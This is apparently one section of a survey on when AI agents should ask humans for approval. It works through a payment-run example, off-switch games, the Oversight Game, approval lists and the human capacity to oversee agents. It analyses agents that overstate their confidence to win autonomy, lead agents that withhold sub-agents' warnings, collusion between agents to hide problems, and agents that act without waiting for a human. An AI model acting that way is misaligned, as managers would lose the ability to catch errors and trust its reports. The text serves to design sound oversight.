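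Asking at every step is best, but asking at half of them is worse than not asking at all. A lone question costs 10 and saves only about 7, because one of the other 19 steps will probably ruin the file anyway. If the agent has asked at the other 19, the last question saves 16. The value of asking at one step therefore depends on what happens at the others, which a single-step threshold doesn't account for. Using the cost of the whole task to set each step's threshold doesn't always fix the problem. If a rejected file cost 300, the threshold would be 0.967, and the agent would spend 200 on questions to avoid an expected loss of 167.

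A single review of the finished file would be better still, as long as nothing irreversible happens first. People may also review whole pieces of work more carefully than individual actions. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans its coding agent presents but only 3% of its requests to act, although a plan may contain more to object to.

In a delegation chain, different agents carry out the steps, and a sub-agent may not know how many other steps there are, so the lead agent is better placed to set the sub-agents' thresholds. For a 95% chance that 20 independent steps all succeed, each must succeed with probability 0.95^(1/20), or about 99.7%. But if a single misreading of the manager's request were behind every error, 20 steps that each succeed 96% of the time would also all succeed together 96% of the time, and the stricter threshold would produce many needless questions.

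### Asking partway through

An agent often finds out that a problem is too hard for it only after it has started. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) treats asking as an optimal-stopping problem, in which the agent decides after each step whether to continue or hand the problem to a helper. The helper in the paper is a stronger, more expensive model, but the same formulas apply to any helper, including a human, whose cost and chance of being right are known.

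The agent keeps a running estimate of the probability that its finished answer will be correct. Each step produces a signal, such as how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible next words, and the agent updates the odds of success:

new odds = old odds × (frequency of the signal in runs that succeed ÷ its frequency in runs that fail)

Suppose the agent starts with a 60% chance of success, which is odds of 1.5. If hesitation is twice as common in runs that fail as in runs that succeed, one hesitant step halves the odds to 0.75, a 43% chance. Another halves them to 0.375, or 27%. (Shaikh adds logarithms instead of multiplying, which gives the same result.) The developer has to learn these frequencies from past runs with known outcomes, since neither hesitation nor fluency proves whether an answer is right. The formula treats the signals as independent once the outcome is fixed,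 so if one confusing sentence produces a dozen hesitant words, the formula counts them as a dozen pieces of evidence.

If the only alternative to handing over now is to finish alone, the agent should hand over when

chance of success < *q* − *γ*/*L* + (*T* − *t*)*κ*/*L*

Here *q* is the chance that the helper is right, *γ* is the penalty for handing over, *L* is the penalty for a wrong answer, and *κ* is the penalty for each of the *T* − *t* remaining steps. At the last step, the rule is the same as the one for a human who can err. In Shaikh's simulation, *q* is 0.9, *γ* is 0.15, *L* is 1, *κ* is 0.002 and there are 40 steps, so the threshold starts at 0.828 and falls to 0.75.

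That rule performs badly because it ignores the option of waiting for more evidence. The agent starts with a 60% chance of success, well below the threshold of 0.828, so it hands over 62% of tasks after one step. The optimal policy can be computed by working backwards from the last step, finding the best choice at each step given what the agent will do later. In the simulation, this gives thresholds between 0.02 and 0.08 until the last step, where the threshold rises to 0.75. With these thresholds, the agent handed over 40% of tasks instead of 68%, and 96.0% of final answers were correct instead of 93.4%.

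An agent can wait like this only while its steps are harmless. Shaikh's agent is writing an answer, so an extra step takes a little computing time. If a batch agent's next step is a payment, the last safe moment to ask is before it pays, however much it might learn from paying.

These rules depend on the agent's estimates being well calibrated. Shaikh proves that, under the simple threshold rule, errors in those estimates add at most *L* × their average size to the expected loss, where *L* is the loss from a wrong action. With *L* at 200 and an average error of 6 percentage points, the limit is 12 per decision. The overconfident agent at the start of this section lost 10. Other thresholds, including those found by working backwards, add a further term to the limit. The worst cases are failures that look like successes. When Shaikh made 30% of the failing runs in the simulation produce the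 signals of successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%, and the agent asked for help on 37% of tasks instead of 47%.

Shaikh then tried a simpler version, with one constant threshold, on 257 programming tasks. A small model solved 62.3% of them and a larger one 80.9%. The running estimate was no better than chance at the start of an answer, but by the end it gave a higher score to a success than to a failure about 76% of the time. With a threshold of 0.5, the small model handed over 37% of tasks, on average 29% of the way through, and the pair solved 74.7% of all tasks. Choosing which tasks to hand over only after the small model had finished used about 40% more tokens (the word fragments that models produce) for the same accuracy. That comparison counts tokens from both models equally, though, and by that measure giving every task to the larger model might have used the fewest tokens.

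The test also shows why *q* is easy to overestimate. The larger model solved 81% of all tasks but only 56% of those the smaller model had failed. Likewise, a manager may be right about nearly all invoices but right much less often about the unusual ones an agent asks about.

### Irreversible harm and unfamiliar situations

Setting a threshold for asking requires an estimate of how much harm an error would do and a reliable probability that it will happen. Harm that no later success can make up for is hard to quantify, and an agent's confidence is least reliable in situations unlike any it has met before. Most learning algorithms with proven guarantees avoid these problems by assuming the agent can recover from any mistake, so it can try everything and see what works.

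*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) drops that assumption. In each round of its model, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a *mentor*, who shows what they would do. Every action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent's score is the product of these probabilities over all rounds, so one certain catastrophe reduces the score to zero. The agent never sees the probabilities and learns only from the mentor's answers. Its *regret* is the mentor's score minus its own.

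The agent can learn from those answers because of an assumption called local generalisation, which says that what is safe in one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

difference in safety between the mentor's action here and the mentor's action from another situation ≤ *L* × distance between the situations

(*L* is now a constant that limits how quickly safety can change, not the cost of an error.)

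This is not enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks in only a vanishing share of rounds is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, and the agent learns nothing about one section from an answer in another. For example, suppose the agent asks 1,000 questions over a million rounds, and there are 10,000 sections. It has to guess in the sections where it never asks, which are at least nine in ten, and it makes about 450,000 mistakes there. If *L* is 1, each mistake has an average chance of one in 40,000 of causing a catastrophe, and the chance of surviving them all is less than one in 50,000.

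The positive result also assumes that the mentor's way of deciding belongs to a known family of rules simple enough to learn. (Formally, the family must have a finite Littlestone dimension, or a finite VC dimension with situations that aren't too concentrated. Both measure how many patterns of decisions a family can fit.) A standard learning method proposes an action based on what it has learned from occasional random questions to the mentor. The agent then looks for the nearest past situation in which it asked because the case was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that action. If that situation is too far from the current one, the agent asks again. The learning method limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the distance check limits the harm from each mistake.

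With this algorithm, both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks a question approach zero as the planned length of the run increases. Regret here is the agent's total extra chance of catastrophe over the run, not an average per round. The agent achieves both results by being stricter about what counts as familiar when the run is longer. Plaut and colleagues prove the same guarantee when harms add up instead of multiplying, so it covers both a single ruinous failure and a series of smaller irreversible losses.

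An agent could avoid every catastrophe by doing nothing useful. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) therefore also require the agent to earn rewards in a world where an action can permanently change what is possible later. In their "Heaven or Hell" problem, one action leads to high reward forever and another leads to low reward forever. An agent can't learn which is which by trial and error, but it can find out by asking the mentor once.

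The proof first turns a method that learns from constant feedback into one that learns only when it asks. It then has the agent also ask in unfamiliar situations, so that it avoids catastrophe. Finally, it shows that any agent with a general guarantee of this kind must also perform nearly as well as the mentor. The average shortfall per round and the share of rounds with a question both approach zero. If the mentor is mediocre, however, the agent is only guaranteed to do nearly as well as that mentor.

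The number of questions can still be very large. It grows in proportion to *T*^((2*n*+1)/(2*n*+2)), where *T* is the number of rounds and *n* is the number of features that describe a situation. Ignoring constants, a million rounds would require about 32,000 questions with one feature and about 530,000 with ten. The agent also needs a perfect way to measure how unfamiliar a situation is, and nobody has one. Plaut and colleagues say their algorithm isn't ready for practical use.

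Asking a human when a case is unfamiliar is useful even without the guarantee, but much depends on how the system describes a case. The $48,000 invoice looks like dozens of earlier ones if the checking agent compares only supplier and amount, but it stands out if the agent also compares bank accounts.

Sometimes there is nobody to ask, for instance when the manager is asleep. Liaw and Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, study an agent that can only act or abstain. Acting can gain at most 1 but can lose any amount, while abstaining always gives 0. They prove that an agent that acts in the first round regardless of what it sees can have an infinite expected loss. They also prove that if every situation is far from any familiar case, no method can guarantee learning when to act, because there is no safe way to find out. Their own method acts only within a trusted region around the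 familiar cases, and only where the evidence so far doesn't show that acting is harmful. In a payment run, unlike in their model, abstaining may incur a late fee, but that loss is limited, while the loss from a fraudulent payment may be very large.

### Fixed lists of actions that need approval

The main alternative to a threshold is a list of actions that always need approval. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes a model trained to ask before actions that affect the outside world, such as sending an email or completing a purchase. In tests, it asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considers an underestimate. For the most serious kinds of action, the rate was 100% for financial transactions and changes to permissions, and 99.9% for high-stakes messages. These figures don't show how often it asked needlessly.

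The big advantage of a list over a threshold is that an agent can't skip asking just because it is overconfident. A program outside the model can enforce the list, and the manager knows in advance which decisions the agent will refer to them. A list also suits reserved actions, where the issue is who has the right to decide. If the manager has kept the power to release payments, the batch agent needs approval even if it is 99.99% sure the batch is correct.

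But lists tend to produce too many questions. According to Anthropic, users of its coding agent Claude Code approved 97% of permission requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the requests switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with agents and files, and found that user review had contributed to 105. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve actions automatically. In 31, the request gave the user too little information. A request to run `python3 setup.py`, for example, looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code is in that file. Like any written limit, a list also covers only what somebody thought of in advance.

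Some products decide when to ask by estimating an action's risk, rather than using a plain list or the agent's confidence in itself. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval systems, notes that Microsoft's Agent Framework can escalate when the agent's confidence is low, while the coding tool Cursor asks when it estimates that an action is high-risk. In August 2026, Anthropic made a similar risk check the default for many Claude Code users. A separate classifier examines each action and blocks those that seem irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system returns to manual approval. The classifier blocked 89% of the dangerous commands from the study in which people had caught 13.6%. Anthropic still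 recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Lists and thresholds also work well together. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks some actions outright, allows low-risk ones automatically and sends everything else to a human, with actions sorted by how reversible they are and how much damage they could do. A threshold could reduce the number that reach the human. The payment run might use these rules:

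| Action | Rule |
|---|---|
| Send supplier records outside the company | Never |
| Release money | Always get the manager's approval for the finished batch |
| Include a payment to an account that isn't on file | Always ask, naming the account |
| Accept an invoice as matching its purchase order | Ask if the chance of being right is below 1 − (20 ÷ the amount at risk) |
| Draft the payment file | Go ahead |

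Only the rule for matching invoices depends on the checking agent's own judgement of how accurate it is. Past results can show how often that agent is right, but often only the agent itself can report that a particular invoice looks odd. It has little reason to do so if the lead agent treats every question as a failure to finish the job.

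## Making it worthwhile for an agent to ask

Suppose a developer trains the checking agent with one point for each invoice it handles correctly and nothing for a mistake or a question. An agent that is 30% sure of its answer earns an average of 0.3 points by guessing and none by asking, so it learns never to ask. If a mistake loses 19 points instead, asking is better whenever the chance of being right is below 95%. Whether an agent has a reason to follow the cost-based threshold for asking therefore depends on how the developer scores it and on what the people above it do with its questions.

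### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this problem as a game between a robot and a human. The robot aims to maximise the human's utility but is unsure how much the human would like a particular action. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off. Switching off gives a utility of 0.

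Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −30 with probability 0.2, and the human knows which.

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for a human who is always right | 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8 |
| Wait for a human who errs 10% of the time | 0.8 × 0.9 × 10 − 0.2 × 0.1 × 30 = 6.6 |

Waiting for a perfect judge beats acting by 6, the expected harm that the veto prevents (0.2 × 30). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for such a judge is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. The robot therefore has a reason to keep its off switch working, whereas the shutdown rewards that Soares and colleagues studied could at best make an agent indifferent to the switch.

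The robot has this reason to wait only because the human's decision depends on how good the action is. If the switch went off at random, the robot would gain nothing by waiting. It also gains nothing by waiting for a manager who approves every batch unread, because waiting is then worth the same 2 as acting, minus the loss from the delay.

### Certain agents and unreliable humans

A robot that is certain of its goal has no reason to wait for the human if the human can err. If it is sure that the action is worth +10, acting gives 10, while waiting for a human who errs 10% of the time gives 9. With these payoffs and this human, the robot also does better by acting alone when it is only nearly certain, meaning more than about 96% sure that the action is good. This policy is sensible when the robot's confidence is accurate, but overconfidence makes it dangerous.

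A designer can't fix this by making the robot as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. Extra uncertainty gave it a stronger reason to wait but made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models a robot that estimates the human's preferences from what the human communicates. In this model, if the human is not fully rational, the robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain, and even then it may not. Nayebi's approach ranks the agent's objectives in a strict order instead of relying on uncertainty.

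The robot may also stop being uncertain about what the human wants. In the off-switch game, the human's decision is its only source of information about this. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might prefer to learn from them first and then decide alone. The incentive to ask lasts only while the human knows something useful that the robot can't find out more easily elsewhere, such as what a supplier said on the phone.

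Unreliable humans weaken the incentive, but it can survive a lot of error. With the payoffs in the table, waiting beats acting until the human errs about 43% of the time. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) also allows for irrational humans, and treats the robot's uncertainty as a random draw by Nature so that standard game theory applies. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that people err less when more is at stake:

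chance of approving = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−*U*/β))

*U* is the value of the action and β is how erratic the human is. If β is 10, the human approves the good action 73% of the time and the bad one 5% of the time, and waiting is worth about 5.6.

If the human never blocked a good action but caught only 13.6% of bad ones, the same share that testers caught in Anthropic's study, waiting would be worth 2.8. Asking wouldn't be worthwhile if it reduced that value by more than 0.8.

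### When the agent and the human know different things

The original game assumes that the human knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a human wants to delete some files and knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system. An assistant gets the deletion code from another agent and can see whether it was written for version 1.0 (legacy code) or 2.0 (modern code). All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

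| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 (the computer crashes) |
| Version 2.0 | −1 (the code fails harmlessly) | +5 |

If the assistant always waits, the human learns nothing about the code from its request. A human on version 1.0 expects (3 − 5) ÷ 2 = −1 from approving, and so refuses. A human on version 2.0 approves. The average result is (−1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1. The assistant would do better to run legacy code at once and wait only when the code is modern. A human on version 1.0 who receives a request would then know that the code is dangerous and should refuse, and the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5) ÷ 4 = 1.75. So an assistant should sometimes act without asking, even if it shares all the human's goals and the human is perfectly rational.

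If the assistant can tell the human which code it has, the human can choose correctly in all four cases, for an average result of 2, and the assistant can always wait. Smaller improvements in communication may make the assistant wait less often. Garber and colleagues prove that adding one message to a small set can turn an assistant that always waits into one that almost never does. Giving the human more information can also reduce asking. In a variant with three versions, the assistant always waits if the human sees only the first digit of the version number. If the human sees the whole number, the assistant waits for only one of the two types of code, though the average result rises from 1 to 1⅓.

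More information never lowers the best achievable payoff in this model, so less asking isn't necessarily bad. But a payoff may leave out things people care about, as Garber and colleagues point out. The finance manager reserved the decision to release payments and may want to keep it even if an agent would decide slightly better. The model also assumes, as the original game does, that asking a question doesn't itself lower the payoff. Freedman and Gleave showed in 2022 that the original game's main results require this assumption. In the first table, if asking lowered the payoff by more than 6, the robot would have no reason to ask a perfect judge.

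### How the Oversight Game works

Overman and Bayati extend the off-switch game to tasks with many steps, during which the agent and the human both learn when oversight is worthwhile. They add a control layer to an existing agent without retraining it. At each step, the agent proposes an action, and the control layer chooses to *play*, which means going ahead, or to *ask*. The human chooses to *trust* or to *oversee* at the same time, because a busy person has to decide how closely to watch before knowing whether the agent will ask.

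| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | The proposed action goes ahead | The proposed action goes ahead |
| Agent asks | The proposed action goes ahead | The human can keep the action, replace it or shut the system down |

The main results apply if this is a *potential game*, which has a single function, called the potential, for both players. When one player changes its policy (its rule for choosing at each step) and the other doesn't, the potential changes by the same amount as that player's value. The simplest case is a team game, in which both players receive the same reward and the potential is its expected total. If each player keeps improving its own value by a suitable learning method, the two end up at or near a Nash equilibrium.

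In a potential game, the human's value equals the potential plus a remainder that depends only on the agent's policy. The first theorem also needs the "ask-burden" assumption, that this remainder doesn't fall when the agent switches from asking to playing. Then, if switching at some step doesn't make the agent worse off, it can't make the human worse off either. For example, if the agent gains 3 by playing, the potential rises by 3. The human's remainder stays the same or rises, so the human gains at least 3.

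The second theorem covers a team game with this shared reward at each step:

reward = −(penalty if the action is unsafe) − (cost if the agent asks) − (cost if the human oversees)

Suppose at least one pair of policies never leads to an unsafe action. Among all such pairs, the one with the lowest oversight cost is stable, meaning that neither player can reduce the cost by changing policy alone while keeping the system safe.

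A related result bounds how much oversight can harm performance on the original task. If each correction reduces expected reward by at most ε, the total loss is at most ε ÷ (1 − γ), where γ is the weight on a reward one step later relative to one now. With γ at 0.99, corrections that each reduce expected reward by 0.1 could reduce it by up to 10 in total.

### The grid and tool-use experiments

Overman and Bayati first trained an agent to cross a 10 × 12 grid, then put lava across its usual route. The simulated human could recognise lava but didn't know the way to the goal, so it oversaw the agent by replacing the proposed move with a random safe one. The penalty was 50 for stepping into lava and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. Within 2,500 rounds of training, the rate of violations fell from about 15% to zero, and the rates at which the agent asked and the human oversaw both fell from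 about 50% to 28%. In another run, the human's penalty for overseeing was 0.5 and the agent's penalty for asking was 0.05. The agent then asked at about 40% of steps and the human oversaw at about 32%, so some questions went unanswered, but there were still no violations.

The second experiment used 144 scenarios adapted from ToolEmu, a benchmark of risky tasks for agents that use tools. In one, a user asks for a smart lock to admit everyone invited to a party from 8 p.m., but doesn't say when their access should end. Asking and overseeing at the two risky steps has an expected reward of about 21, compared with −32 for never asking and −18 for always asking.

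Overman and Bayati trained two copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model separately, one as the agent and one as the human, on 114 scenarios, and tested them on the other 30. Averaged over ten runs, the agent asked at 99.4% of risky steps and 3.9% of safe ones, and the simulated human oversaw at 99.8% and 2.7%. Both models had started at about 85% for risky steps and 40% to 50% for safe ones, so a large part of what they learned was to stop intervening needlessly.

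This shows that a shared reward can teach two language models to coordinate without sending each other messages. It is weak evidence about a real manager, since the "human" was a model that saw the same description of each step. Those descriptions also made some risks fairly obvious. For example, at one risky step in the smart-lock scenario, the description included the fact that the user had given no end time. A checking agent would have to notice for itself that the manager never mentioned new bank accounts.

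### How much the guarantee assumes

The first theorem assumes most of what it proves. In a potential game, the ask-burden assumption is equivalent to the human's value changing by at least as much as the agent's when the agent stops asking. It follows immediately that the human gains whenever the agent does. Overman and Bayati reasonably treat the conditions as a specification for designers to meet, but meeting them is the difficult part. A batch agent rewarded for speed may gain from an unapproved payment that loses the manager $48,000, and the theorem doesn't apply to that agent.

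They also prove a weaker result for players whose rewards differ slightly. If each player's reward is within κ of a shared one at every step, a switch that benefits the agent can lower the human's total reward by at most 4κ ÷ (1 − γ). With the unequal costs in the grid, κ is 0.5 and γ is 0.99, so the limit is 200, or four times the penalty for stepping into lava.

The second theorem requires someone to list the unsafe actions in every situation. If a program could consult that list while the agent works, it could simply block those actions. The game is more useful when people can recognise harm during training but can't write a rule that detects it in advance.

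A shared reward also doesn't ensure that the players find the safe equilibrium. At a step that leads into lava, the costs in the grid give these results for both players:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
| Agent plays | −50 | −50.1 |
| Agent asks | −50.1 | −0.2 |

Asking and overseeing is an equilibrium, but so is playing and trusting, because neither player can prevent the harm by changing alone. The second equilibrium is worse, but it is fragile here because asking is worthwhile if the human oversees more than 0.2% of the time. It would be much more stable if the expected loss were $100 and a question cost $20, because asking would then be worthwhile only if the human looked at more than 20% of the questions.

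The most important assumption for the payment run is that the human can't intervene when the agent plays, so safety depends entirely on the agent asking. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to isolate the agent's incentives and to represent cases where forced intervention is too costly. If an agent asks at 99.4% of risky steps and its errors are independent, it would miss at least one of 20 such steps in about 11% of runs. For a reserved action, the designer should remove the option to play, as the bank's code check does. The incentive to ask then matters mainly for decisions that nobody reserved.

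Both players in the Oversight Game also see the full situation, while the manager and the agents see only part of theirs. According to *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026), it is unsettled whether a potential game remains a potential game when the players see only part of the situation.

### Questions that carry information

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a game in which the agent and the human each have private information. In one example, a warehouse robot proposes to pull an item quickly from a high shelf. The robot's sensors show that the shelf is about to give way, but the operator can't see this. For the operator, the action is worth 430 on average if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't. The operator thinks there is a 30% chance that the shelf is unsound, so the action seems to be worth 0.7 × 430 −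 0.3 × 840 = 49.

An operator who treats a question as routine will tell the robot to go ahead. Asking costs 100, so a robot that expects this answer doesn't ask, and the load probably falls. If both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a hazard, a question is enough to make the operator stop the action. The robot puts the chance that this operator would mind the hazard at 50%, so the arrangement is worth 0.3 × (0.5 × 840 − 100) = 96 per decision on average.

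Without that understanding, the operator can still learn by watching what happens, but only from accidents. The robot could also keep asking until the operator realises what its questions mean, but in Tong's model this takes one round, during which the harm still occurs. Neither approach is acceptable for a large, irreversible payment, so the manager and the agents should agree in advance on what a question means. If the checking agent asks only when a bank account has changed, the manager can treat any question as a warning, but would learn nothing from being asked about all 120 invoices.

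An agent that values acting alone has a reason to overstate its confidence. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (2026) models such an agent, which under a common scoring rule maximises:

−(accuracy weight) × (reported confidence − true chance of success)² + (autonomy weight) × (chance of approval)

Suppose the accuracy weight is 1, the autonomy weight is 0.01, and the principal lets the agent act alone if it reports a chance of at least 95%. An agent whose true chance is between 85% and 95% then does best by reporting 95%. Raising the requirement to 100% wouldn't solve the problem, because agents with a true chance of 90% or more would report 100%. But if the autonomy weight were only 0.0004 and the requirement were 97%, exactly the agents whose true chance is at least 95% could act alone. The developer should therefore avoid rewarding autonomy for its own sake, and the manager should rely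 on the agent's past results more than on its stated confidence.

### When a lead agent controls what the manager hears

Two models of human organisations show what can be lost when a sub-agent's questions reach the manager only through the lead agent.

In 1982, the economists Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel analysed how much a biased adviser can credibly tell a decision-maker when nobody can verify the advice and lying carries no penalty. Suppose an invoice needs between 0 and 100 minutes of checking, with every amount equally likely. The manager wants to spend exactly the right time. The checking agent knows the right time but always prefers 10 minutes less. If the manager believed exact reports, the agent would understate each one by 10 minutes, so the manager can't rely on them.

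The most informative equilibrium has only two messages, "under 70 minutes" and "over 70 minutes", and the manager responds with 35 or 85 minutes. At exactly 70, the agent would like 60, which is equally far from both responses, so it has no reason to lie. The manager's typical error (the root mean square) is about 18 minutes, compared with 29 for a manager who hears nothing. If the agent chose the time, the error would be only 10 minutes, so Dessein would favour delegating here. If the agent preferred at least 25 minutes less, no message would be credible.

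If a lead agent sits between the checking agent and the manager, it can pass on only what it receives, so the manager learns at most which of the two messages the checking agent sent. If the lead agent wants checks to be more than 25 minutes shorter than the manager does, it would report "under 70" every time, and the manager would learn nothing. A well-behaved sub-agent can't prevent this if all its reports go through the lead agent.

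Jean Tirole's 1986 model of three-level hierarchies adds collusion. A supervisor sometimes finds evidence about a worker, and can hide it from the owner but can't forge it. The worker may offer the supervisor something to keep quiet. In a simplified version, suppose hiding a mistake is worth $300 to the worker. The owner then has to pay the supervisor at least $300 to report it. If learning about the mistake saves the owner $1,000, the net gain falls to $700. If it saves only $200, the owner is better off leaving the mistake hidden. A smaller penalty reduces what the worker would offer for silence, and so what the owner has to pay for a report, which means milder penalties may lead supervisors to report more mistakes.

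Some of this applies to AI agents whatever their motives. A manager can't act on a warning that the lead agent left out, whether the agent wanted to finish sooner or summarised carelessly. The value of a veto also depends only on the probabilities and payoffs, and the tool-use experiment suggests that training can make language models respond to that value. But that experiment had no lead agent, and Tong's results are purely theoretical.

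The predictions about biased advice and collusion are less certain. Crawford and Sobel's two-message result requires an adviser with a stable bias and a listener who allows for it, and language models may not meet either condition. In Tirole's model, the supervisor and worker strike a bargain. AI agents don't normally have money to offer each other, but they may not need it to collude. If a developer scores the lead agent and the checking agent on whether the batch is finished by Friday, both score better when neither mentions a doubtful invoice. Researchers would need to test a complete chain to find out whether agents trained on such a score would keep problems from the manager.

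A developer could give the lead agent at least as much credit for passing on a valid concern as for finishing the batch. Somebody would have to judge which concerns are valid, or the lead agent would have a reason to pass on everything. Rauba and colleagues point to signals such as the warranty on a used car, which reassures buyers because it would be expensive for someone selling a bad car. Evidence may be a better signal for the payment run. If the checking agent has to attach the invoice and the supplier's old bank details to its question, the manager can verify the concern without trusting either agent. The system could also send questions about new bank accounts straight to the manager. This would stop the lead agent from suppressing them, but also from answering the easy ones, so the manager would have more to read.

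## Organising the people who answer

Sending questions about new bank accounts straight to the manager only helps if the manager has time for them and pays attention when answering. A company with hundreds of agents will run into these limits, though one with three may never notice them.

### How many agents one person can serve

In 2000, the economist Luis Garicano published a model of firms as hierarchies of knowledge. Workers handle common problems themselves and pass the rest to a specialist, who spends time on each one. The same arithmetic works when the workers are AI agents. If agents solve a share *p* of their tasks alone, and answering a question takes a fraction *h* of the time an agent spends on a task, one human can serve

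number of agents = 1 ÷ (*h* × (1 − *p*))

If agents solve 90% of tasks alone and a question takes a tenth of a task's time, one person can serve 100 agents. If they solve only 80%, one person can serve 50. A stricter escalation threshold that doubles the number of questions therefore halves the number of agents a person can support. Similarly, a person who takes more care and spends three times as long on each answer can serve only 33 agents instead of 100.

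Specialists in Garicano's model can also pass rare problems further up. Suppose the manager sends a fifth of the questions on to a fraud specialist, who spends as long on each one as the manager does. That specialist can support five managers, and therefore 500 agents.

These figures are upper limits, because they assume a human who does nothing but answer questions and never has to wait for one. Suppose a task takes an hour and a question takes six minutes on average, with questions arriving at random and varying in length. With 90 agents, the manager is busy 90% of the time, and the standard queueing formula gives an average wait of an hour for an answer. With 50 agents, the average wait is 12 minutes. A company that assigns a manager as many agents as the limit allows will have idle agents or a manager who rushes the answers.

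### Whose question comes first

An agent may be able to look up the answer instead of asking a human. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models several agents that share one human, each missing one piece of information. In each period, an agent can search existing records, do work that doesn't need the missing information, or ask. The human is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. After asking, an agent can keep working or searching, and it withdraws the question if it finds the answer first. The model penalises delays, searches, interruptions and answers.

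For a single agent that has finished all its other work, the best policy has two thresholds, both counted in failed searches. One determines when the agent should ask a human, and the other when it should stop searching while it waits for a reply. In one example, there is a 60% chance that the records contain the answer, and a search finds it half the time if it is there. The human is available in half of all periods. Each period of delay costs 1, an answer costs 1 and a search costs 0.1. The agent should ask at once if interrupting the human costs 1.5 or less, after three failed searches if it costs 8, and after six if it costs 60. Once it has asked, it should keep searching until five searches have failed.

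Having other work to do can make it better for an agent to ask a human sooner, because it can do that work while the human answers but not while it searches for the answer itself. An agent with nothing else to do loses little by searching first. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, adding a single unit of work raises the chance that the human has to answer from 50% to 75%. Letting agents withdraw questions can also make it better to ask sooner. In another example, it lowers the total cost from 3.60 to 3.55 and raises the chance of a human answer by 25 percentage points. A company that judged its agents by how rarely they ask would penalise both improvements.

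When several agents wait for the same person, the best order depends on the whole queue. Suppose three invoices are each missing a detail. Delaying invoice A costs 4 per period, and one search has a 75% chance of finding its detail. Delaying B costs 1 per period, and the chance is 10%. Delaying C costs 0.5 per period, and no search can succeed. The table gives the total expected cost if the person is always available and every later decision is the best one.

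| Invoices waiting | Answer A first | Answer B first | Answer C first |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 6.10 | 6.14 | Not applicable |
| A, B and C | 7.65 | 7.36 | 7.86 |

With only A and B waiting, the human should answer the urgent question, A. Once C joins the queue, answering A first would probably leave both B and C waiting. The human should instead answer B while A's agent searches, because that search will probably succeed and free the human for C. C's arrival reverses the best order for A and B without changing either task, so no priority score computed for each task separately can be optimal in every case.

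Calculating the best plan for the whole queue soon becomes impractical, so Wang and colleagues propose an approximation based on pairs of tasks:

price of sharing = cost of two tasks with one human − cost of the same tasks with a human each

Suppose the human is available half the time, and two agents can do nothing but wait for an answer. Each period of delay adds a loss of 4 for one agent and 1 for the other. The human should answer the more urgent question first, so the other agent waits two extra periods on average, and sharing the human adds a loss of 2. In each period, the Pairwise Coordination Policy picks the plan with the lowest immediate loss plus estimated future loss. It estimates the future loss by adding up the loss each task would have alone and the extra loss from sharing for every pair of tasks.

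The estimate is exact when at most two tasks still lack information. The policy costs at most twice the optimum once no search can succeed. There is no such general guarantee while searching is still useful, but in 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, the policy cost 0.07% more than the optimum on average and 1.87% more at worst. It cost 18.2% less than always asking about the most urgent task, 28.7% less than searching once and then asking, and 30.6% less than asking in random order.

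Most of that saving remains without the pairwise prices, which account for how tasks delay each other. A simpler version that only weighs searching against asking for each task came within 1.24% of the optimum. The prices matter more as the queue grows. In separate simulations, they saved 2.3% with four tasks and 12.1% with 48. But when the system underestimated how often the human was available, the simpler version did slightly better. The simpler version could be enough for the manager in the payments example, while someone supervising dozens of agents would have reason to use the prices.

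Wang and colleagues also had an OpenAI model carry out purchasing tasks with a scripted human. The pairwise policy had the lowest average cost in every setting, tying with two others in one. Its saving over the simpler version was largest, at 11.2%, when searches were expensive and the human was available a quarter of the time. That figure is rough because each setting had only ten sets of tasks (the standard deviation across sets was 27.2%), but it is close to the predicted 9.4%.

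People often answer several questions in a row and then go into a meeting, where they can't answer any. The model allows only one answer per period and treats availability in each period as independent of the last, so it can't be used to work out how to have questions ready for when someone can answer several. It also assumes that every answer is correct.

### How carefully people approve requests

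That last assumption is a poor one. In the Anthropic study where testers refused only 13.6% of clearly dangerous commands, the risk check and the testers assessed the same commands. The check blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers blocked only six that the check had allowed.

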